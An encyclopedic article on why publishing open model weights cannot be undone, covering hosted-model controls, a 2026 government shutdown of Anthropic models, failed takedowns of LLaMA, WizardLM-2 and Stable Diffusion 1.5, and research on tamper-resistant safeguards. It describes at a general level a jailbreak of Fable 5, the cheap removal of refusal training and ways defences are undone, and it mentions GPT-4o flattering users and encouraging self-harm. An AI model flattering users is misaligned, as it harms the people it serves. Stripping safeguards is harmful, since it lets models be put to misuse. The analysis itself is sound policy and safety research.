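# Open-weight model release as an irreversible loss of control

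## Open weights and the Collingridge dilemma

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Many other commercial models, including the best-known chatbots, stay on servers their developers control, where the developers can correct them or switch them off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy, whatever anyone later learns about the model's risks. Developers, researchers and governments have argued since at least 2019 about how much this should influence decisions about releasing models.

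The British historian of science David Collingridge described an older form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology only before they know its effects, and that change has become hard by the time they do.

### Weights, hosted models and open source

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. They start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word across eight million web pages. GPT-2 also began to translate, summarise and answer questions, and everything it had learned was stored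 in its parameters.

Once training ends, the weights are an ordinary file. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which is a large download but fits on a single consumer hard drive.

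With a hosted model, the file stays on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model only through a service. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (an API). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that the operator of such an interface can monitor use, limit its rate and block a user at any time, while a copy on someone's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale from closed to open:

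| Form of release | What users can do | Example | Can the developer still withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Yes |
| Hosted application | Use the model inside one app | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Hosted, with an API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, through the service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
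| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) | No |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |

Few downloadable models meet the usual standard for open-source software, which requires the source material and a permissive licence, though people often call them all "open source". Llama's licence restricts use, and Meta supplies the code for running the model but not for training it. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully open-source", but Bengio and colleagues class it as open-weight. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI shared the weights of gpt-oss but withheld the proprietary techniques behind its commercial models. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement first, and Willison credits the company for calling K3 "open weight" rather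 than "open source".

These differences matter little to whether a model can be recalled. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. The admission is notable because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

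Developers who accept that condition benefit, and so do others. Universities and small firms can study and adapt models they could not afford to train. Organisations with sensitive data can run a model without sending the data to anyone, and speakers of minority languages can get versions that a large company would not bother to make. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

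### Collingridge's argument

To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, Collingridge argued, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. His dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can still redirect it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

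Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the motor car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. These effects are now well known, but changing them takes decades.

Research alone does not reveal a technology's effects sooner. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them and scale them up. Collingridge concluded from this that early choices about a technology are made under ignorance, meaning that the decision-maker cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities, and so cannot work out which option has the best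 expected result.

Control, meanwhile, declines because technologies become interdependent, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Roads, fuel supply and housing came to depend on the car, so changing one now means changing the rest. Genus and Stirling highlight other obstacles Collingridge described that later writers tend to skip. For instance, rivalry between firms or states narrows the range of options explored, and experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism.

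Collingridge thought early foresight was hopeless, so he focused on keeping technology controllable. He argued that decision-makers should prefer choices that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be discovered "quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime, and can be fixed quickly at small expense. He regarded "keep your future options open" as the same advice.

Publishing weights does badly on the last part of that test because the obvious remedy, withdrawing them, is impossible. But Croy objects to the test on the grounds that correctability costs money, and that someone who cannot predict anything cannot tell how much to spend on it. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money was wasted. He adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the aim should be to keep the desirable ones. Both objections apply to AI models. A hosted model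 stays correctable, but outsiders cannot examine its internals or count on the same version being available next year. Publishing the weights gives outsiders both options but removes the developer's option to withdraw the model. Croy settles on a weaker rule than Collingridge's, which is that some of the alternatives under development should be correctable.

Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

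### Losing control in a day

Collingridge's cases unfolded over years. Car makers lost the power to redesign the car gradually, but a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them on a specific day. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) launched the model on July 16 as a hosted service and promised the weights by July 27. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reported that the company uploaded them on the 27th to Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. That same day, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most at Moonshot AI's price. For eleven days the company could have withdrawn K3 from everyone, but since the upload it has been able to close only its own service. OpenAI acknowledged the same loss of control when it published gpt-oss, saying that after release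 it could neither add safeguards nor "revoke access".

The inflexible technologies Collingridge studied were large ones, such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, and his warning signs included long lead times, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. A government can still shut a nuclear power station if it will bear the cost, but released weights are hard to withdraw for a different reason: they are easy to copy and store, and nobody keeps a list of who holds them. Ordinary entrenchment adds to the problem as other companies build products on the model and inherit its flaws. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

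In Collingridge's account, knowledge accumulates as a technology spreads, but with open weights it does so unevenly. Outside researchers can examine the model far more closely than any hosted service allows, while the developer can no longer see what people do with it. Tse and colleagues warn that developers then cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Releasing the weights therefore makes it harder to collect some of the evidence that might show the release was a mistake.

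One response is to publish in stages and study each stage before the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says serious research on social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Such plans can fail, as in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot AI's interval was even shorter, at 11 days, and the company said it used the time to settle technical details with hosting partners and software maintainers.

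A developer can fairly easily stop releasing open weights, even though the releases it has already made are hard to undo. OpenAI, for example, published no open-weight language model for almost six years after GPT-2.

Five episodes come up repeatedly in arguments about open weights:

- February to November 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then publishes it in four sizes, smallest first.
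- Early 2023: Meta offers its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days the full weights appear on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1 under the permissive MIT licence and reports performance on par with o1, a closed OpenAI model.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss in two sizes.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3, which by its own account comes close to the strongest closed models but still trails them.

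### What "irreversible" can mean

People who call open-weight releases irreversible may be making a claim about the file, the capability or the harm, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim that nobody can delete every copy of the file is the narrowest and the best supported. Repositories such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy or finds one elsewhere still has it. Meta could not recover every copy of LLaMA after the leak. It is still unclear how many copies survive a removal and how hard they are to find. Download counts, re-uploads and the record of past takedowns can help answer these questions.

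The claim about the capability, that nobody can take the ability away from those who want it, can be false even when the claim about the file is true. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running K3, and Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors alone for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, would cost $200,000 or more. The file is of little use to someone who has no such machine and can't find a company willing to rent one out. Smaller models need less hardware, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a reduced version of R1 runs on a personal computer.

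A capability can also spread without anyone sharing the model's files. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and gain time for discussion. Three months later, it released the second-smallest version, partly because it judged that many groups could already train an equivalent. Deleting every copy of GPT-2 would not have removed the ability to generate similar text. To judge a claim that a model's release is irreversible, one needs to know how much the model costs to run and how soon others can build an equivalent.

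Another claim is that people can neither prevent nor repair the harm. Whether it is true depends on the kind of damage and the defences against it. An organisation with offline backups can rebuild its computers after an attack, but no one can restore a lost life. The claim is also not specific to open weights, because people misuse hosted models too.

Arguments about release often move from the claim that a model's weights will stay available to the claim that they will cause harm, without separating the two. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They had the BitTorrent copies as proof that the file would stay available, but much less evidence of harm. They cited automated Tinder conversations and a derived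 chatbot that Stanford researchers had taken offline over its false answers, and said it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model.

GPT-2 shows that a model can be open to misuse, and its release irreversible, without strong evidence that anyone has misused it. Before the last stage of the release, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies demonstrated that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI still published the full weights, which it could not then recall. After looking for misuse for nine months, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it added that it could not be aware of every threat.

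## Which controls end at publication, and what attempts to withdraw models have achieved

The developer of a hosted model can see every request, and nearly everything else it can do about misuse depends on that. A copy on someone else's computer sends nothing back to the developer, so OpenAI had to rely on outside evidence when it looked for misuse of GPT-2. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list seven things a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They argue that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all seven for that copy.

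A company that publishes a model therefore loses control over each downloaded copy. If it also runs the model as a service, it keeps its controls over that service's customers, though a customer it bans can switch to a downloaded copy.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can log requests and answers and search them for abuse | The developer sees nothing the user does not choose to share |
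| Suspending users | The host can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updating safeguards | The host can change its filters for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to run a filter at all |
| Fixing flaws | The host can replace the model behind the service | The developer can offer a corrected version, but the flawed one still works |
| Rolling back | The host can return everyone to an earlier version | Each user chooses which version to run |
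| Shutting down | The host can stop serving the model | The copy runs for as long as its holder has the hardware |

### What the host's controls do in practice

Monitoring matters most when a developer expects its safeguards to fail some of the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, the company tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or resource-intensive, and to detect and stop any that succeeded. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study the attempts, a policy it admits hurts its relationship with customers. Without this kind of monitoring, a developer of open weights has to rely on making jailbreaks harder before release.

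Many safeguards are separate programs that run beside the model. Classifiers, for example, are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such filters can be very valuable to publish along with the weights, but anyone running the model can simply leave them off. (Protections built into the weights themselves raise a different problem.)

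Casper and colleagues illustrate rollback with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not suggest that gpt-oss had a comparable fault.

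Fixing flaws is even harder when other people have built on the model. They retrain it for new purposes, merge it with other models or compress it to run on cheaper machines, then publish the results, which others modify again. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to these derivatives. The developer's repairs to the original do not carry over either, so the maker of each derivative has to hear about a repair, want it and redo the work. However, anyone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can try to fix their own copy without waiting for the developer.

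### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government used Anthropic's control over its servers to cut off everyone's access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

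On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it, on national security grounds, to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the effect "a global kill switch" and noted that the company pulled the models within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

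The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work. It reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

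They did not have to settle this before acting, because the government could reverse the order. Access came back in steps:

- June 26: the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- June 30: the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models.
- July 1: Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, 19 days after switching it off.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic said it would keep working to reduce these false alarms. Because Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled, nobody could keep using it without the new classifier.

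In Collingridge's terms this was a correctable decision, whichever side was right about the danger. If the government was mistaken, its mistake deprived users of the model for 19 days. That was not a small loss, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some advocates of open weights cite the episode as a reason not to depend on hosted models. The shutdown was also incomplete, because it did not affect the answers people had saved from Fable 5 over the previous three days.

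Such an order could not have worked on published weights. Commerce needed to reach only one company because, as Rozenshtein notes, the weights of a model served through an API never leave that company's servers. If Anthropic had instead published the weights on June 9, people in many countries would have had three days to copy them by the evening of June 12. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to delete the download page and stop running the model, but people who had copied the weights would not have received the letter, and many would have been outside US jurisdiction.

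US export regulations include an exception for software that has already spread widely, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far not been subject to export licensing because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them elsewhere.

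### LLaMA: takedown requests after a leak

Meta opened LLaMA to researchers under a noncommercial licence on February 24, 2023, and the model leaked a week later. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the leak began with a BitTorrent link to the entire package on the message board 4chan. People who download a file with BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available, and that someone had asked for a torrent link to be added to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

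Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. The week after the leak, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests for those copies and that one user's GitHub repository was already offline. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights.

In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, Meta accused a repository called llama-dl of hosting the model or helping people download it, and said that most copies of the repository made by other users did the same. The next day, GitHub applied the takedown notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

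By the time of the GitHub takedowns, torrents of LLaMA had been circulating for more than two weeks, so the model remained available without anyone re-uploading it. The takedowns removed many repositories from a site that many developers use every day, and showed law-abiding companies that hosting LLaMA carried a legal risk. But they had no effect on files that people exchanged directly. In a June letter published by Hawley's office, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley still described the model as available to anyone, "without monitoring or oversight".

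Later that year the French company Mistral deliberately used the same channel, announcing its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a torrent link on Twitter. 404 Media covered the release under the headline *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*.

### WizardLM-2: removal within hours

Whereas Meta was trying to withdraw a model that others had leaked, Microsoft released WizardLM-2 itself in mid-April 2024 and changed its mind within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* summarises a report that Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether the model can produce violent or disturbing content, for example. The team behind WizardLM-2, at Microsoft Research Asia, had skipped this step. In an April 16 post reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally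 missed the "toxicity testing" and was completing it quickly.

The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it before the deletion and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One user uploaded a converted version, *WizardLM-2-8x22B_exl2_3.25bpw*, to Hugging Face on April 16, the day the team apologized. Android Authority also found that the team's own Discord channel had a link to multiple copies.

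At least one company that rents out access to models also kept WizardLM-2 available after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI had added the model to its service just before the withdrawal, kept it there as an "experimental" offering, and published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI, which had a commercial interest in the model, therefore published a test that Microsoft should have completed before release.

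Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta, which had never given the public permission to share LLaMA and so could complain of copyright infringement. The converted copy of WizardLM-2 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the files. A developer that regrets releasing a model under such a licence can ask others to delete their copies, but has little basis for compelling them.

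The withdrawal stopped Microsoft from distributing an untested model on its own pages, which may have been its main concern, but it did little to limit the model's availability. In July 2026, more than two years later, an unofficial copy on Hugging Face, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Even a complete recall would have removed little of the underlying ability, because the team had made WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral that anyone could still download.

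### Stable Diffusion 1.5: removal after nearly two years

The New York company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Researchers at Stanford later found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material in a dataset that the model's developers had used to train it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) recounts how a group of AI safety experts asked Hugging Face and Civitai, two model-sharing sites, why they still offered the model. In late August 2024 it disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face.

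The experts believed their questions had prompted the removal, but Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. In the month before, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times, making it the site's most popular image generator.

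Again, copies existed elsewhere before the removal. Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told the experts it would remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse. Replacements also appeared on Hugging Face, though it is unclear exactly when the first did. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* introduces one of them as a mirror of Runway's "now deprecated" page and says it has no connection with the company. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, told people who relied on the old address to switch to a different one.

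Nothing appears to have been lost. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* directs users to a file described there as "hash-identical" to the one Runway uploaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The archivists say they are keeping the model for technical reasons such as testing older software.

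Runway's removal of the model eliminated its most convenient source and broke programs that downloaded it from there. Anyone who noticed the problem could fix it by changing the download address.

### The arithmetic of copies

A simple calculation shows why recalls of this kind fail even when most people cooperate. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model, that its developer asks them all to delete it, and that each does so with probability 0.99. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy remains is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

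0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, or about 1 in 23,000.

On average ten copies survive, and one is enough for the model to spread again. The result depends heavily on the number of holders:

| Holders | Average number of copies left | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | less than 1 in 10^43 |

For an even chance that all 1,000 holders of a model delete their copies, each would need about a 99.93% chance of doing so, which leaves about a 1 in 1,400 chance of refusing or forgetting.

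The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and dropping it can greatly change the answer. GitHub, for example, removed 403 repositories after a single notice, without each owner deciding separately. Suppose that one platform holds 900 of the 1,000 copies and deletes them all with probability 0.99, and that the other 100 holders still decide separately, each with the same probability of deleting. The chance that no copies remain rises to 0.99^101, or about 36%. If a single operator controls all 1,000 copies, the chance is 99%, and the model is in effect a hosted one again. A recall is far more likely to work if the copies are still concentrated in a few places.

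Other features of real cases make success less likely. The calculation treats every holder as equally likely to delete, but some people keep copies on purpose, as the archivists of Stable Diffusion 1.5 do. If 990 holders are certain to delete and 10 are certain to refuse, the average probability of deletion is still 0.99, but the chance of removing every copy is zero. For independent holders with a given average, the chance is highest when all are equally likely to delete, so 1 in 23,000 is the best case. The calculation also treats the number of holders as fixed, but people keep copying during a recall, and news of a withdrawal may prompt some of them to save a copy.

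Nobody knows how many people hold a particular model. A server that fetches the file each time it starts can be counted many times, so the 6 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could represent far fewer holders. But Hugging Face's count leaves out torrents, copies passed between colleagues and downloads from other sites. This uncertainty hardly matters for the most popular models, because even a thousand independent holders make a complete recall very unlikely.

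### Whether removal still reduces use

People who ask for a takedown may only want fewer people to use the model, since few of them expect it to erase every copy. Takedowns probably do reduce use, because casual users tend to take what the main platforms offer and most people eventually move on to newer models. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

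The three withdrawals provide little direct evidence about whether withdrawing a model reduces its downloads. WizardLM-2 was back on Hugging Face within about a day, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 never left Civitai, so neither case shows what would happen if every main platform removed a model and kept it off. Measuring the effect would require download figures for the same model before and after withdrawal, totaled across all its copies. Figures for a single copy can be misleading. One duplicate of the Stable Diffusion archive had only 3 downloads in a month, but its page points users to a different copy, and developers were still converting weights from the main community mirror in 2026.

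Use of WizardLM-2 does seem to have declined. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* listed only one company still hosting the model in June 2026, and the unofficial copy's 9,808 monthly downloads were about a third of one percent of gpt-oss-120b's. Microsoft's withdrawal may have contributed, but so may the release of better models over two years, and these numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

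An open-weight model can remain in wide use as it ages. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly two years old, and Stability AI had released later versions, but it was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face in the month before Runway removed it. People had built hundreds of derivatives on it, which gave them reasons to keep using it.

Removal also has the least effect on the users who cause the most concern. Someone who makes abusive images with a customised version of Stable Diffusion already has the file and can keep using it after the original page closes. Removal may still deter newcomers without much skill or patience, which is a real benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how much of the harm comes from casual users, which varies with the type of misuse.

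Even when an old model falls out of use, the risk may not decrease. People usually abandon a model because they have found a better one, and if the replacement is also open-weight, the same ability is at least as easy to get as before.

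## Whether safeguards can survive publication

People who download a model can leave off separate filters, so only protections in the weights themselves are certain to reach all of them. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove these refusals from open weights at low cost. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that this is possible because refusal training does not change the knowledge stored in the model.

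A durable safeguard is a protection built into a model's weights that is meant to survive modification by users. The two main methods researchers have tried are training a finished model to resist modification and leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that users who modify the model can extract little of it.

### Training a model to resist modification

During training, some methods of the first kind simulate an attempt to retrain the model, then adjust the weights so that such an attempt achieves less. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics.

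Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found the best defences last only several hundred steps when others test them. To make results comparable, the paper introduces a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences.

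The researchers tried nine kinds of modification on each model, with 40 settings each, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 for compliance after at least one modification. The most effective of the five defences lowered the highest compliance score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as vulnerable in preliminary tests.

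Retraining on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less, so a company that adapts a model for its own business can weaken the safeguards by accident. The scores do not measure whether the answers would help someone cause harm.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why such defences are hard to strengthen. Many of them work by slowing further training. How many steps training needs depends on a quantity called L, which measures how sharply the slope of the model's error can change as the weights change. A large L forces training to take tiny steps. Rosati and colleagues designed a defence that greatly raises L while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. In their experiments, ordinary retraining then broke down.

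Rosati and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo any defence in a broad class that includes their own. The effort required grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so making the defence a thousand times stronger adds a fixed amount of effort instead of multiplying it by a thousand. The researchers still think these methods are useful against accidental misuse, but that stopping determined attackers will require methods that do more than slow training down.

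### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best-known test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats. They then tested the models with questions about facts that are relevant to such threats but harmless in themselves.

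The filter began with a list of keywords. About 92% of documents in the main training stage contained too few of these terms to be flagged and passed without further checks. The strictest version discarded the rest. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review flagged documents in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

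The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

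The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, describes as surprising how little effect removing roughly a tenth of the training data had on most benchmarks.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up in every test. This weakness matters more if the model can combine or apply information in ways its user could not, and less if the information is easy to find, since a person who can look it up gains little from having a model read it.

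How much protection 10,000 steps provides is also debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be the main obstacle, because the harmless dataset and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent could be much harder to assemble.

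In a later, less favourable test, Rosati and colleagues retrained the strictly filtered model with different settings, and it scored above 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps. Earlier defences of the other kind failed after 20 to 66 steps under the same settings, so filtering still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the original study. Some of the improvement may have been in test-taking, since O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, which is why they relied on harder subsets. Even so, the result suggests that the 10,000-step figure reflects the particular test more than the model.

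Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Cybersecurity is harder because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge.

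OpenAI tried a weaker form of filtering on its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing an existing filter for hazardous material that roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the larger gpt-oss model still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset.

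Filtering may not keep working as models improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering becomes more effective with scale, but warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Developers also have to decide early whether to filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that filtering requires large datasets, substantial computing power and access to the training process. A developer that discovers a danger in a finished model would have to train it again.

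### Modular training

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. To offer a full version to vetted laboratories and a restricted one to the public, a developer would have to train two models, which is very expensive for the largest ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from a single training run.

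Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. A modified layer turns its input x into

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x),

where E₁ is the general part, which always runs, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not.

When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses the general part and the virology module together to predict the next word. The module always learns from this text, but the general part learns only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge should accumulate in the module. During training on general text, the developer sometimes switches on a module at random. This keeps general performance from depending on which modules are present. Deleting the virology module afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

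Roland and colleagues tested this first on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data from the start. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, because a filter cannot remove unlabelled text. In that test, the model with deleted modules predicted the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through.

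The method also worked about as well as filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones, and the danger depends on absolute ability.

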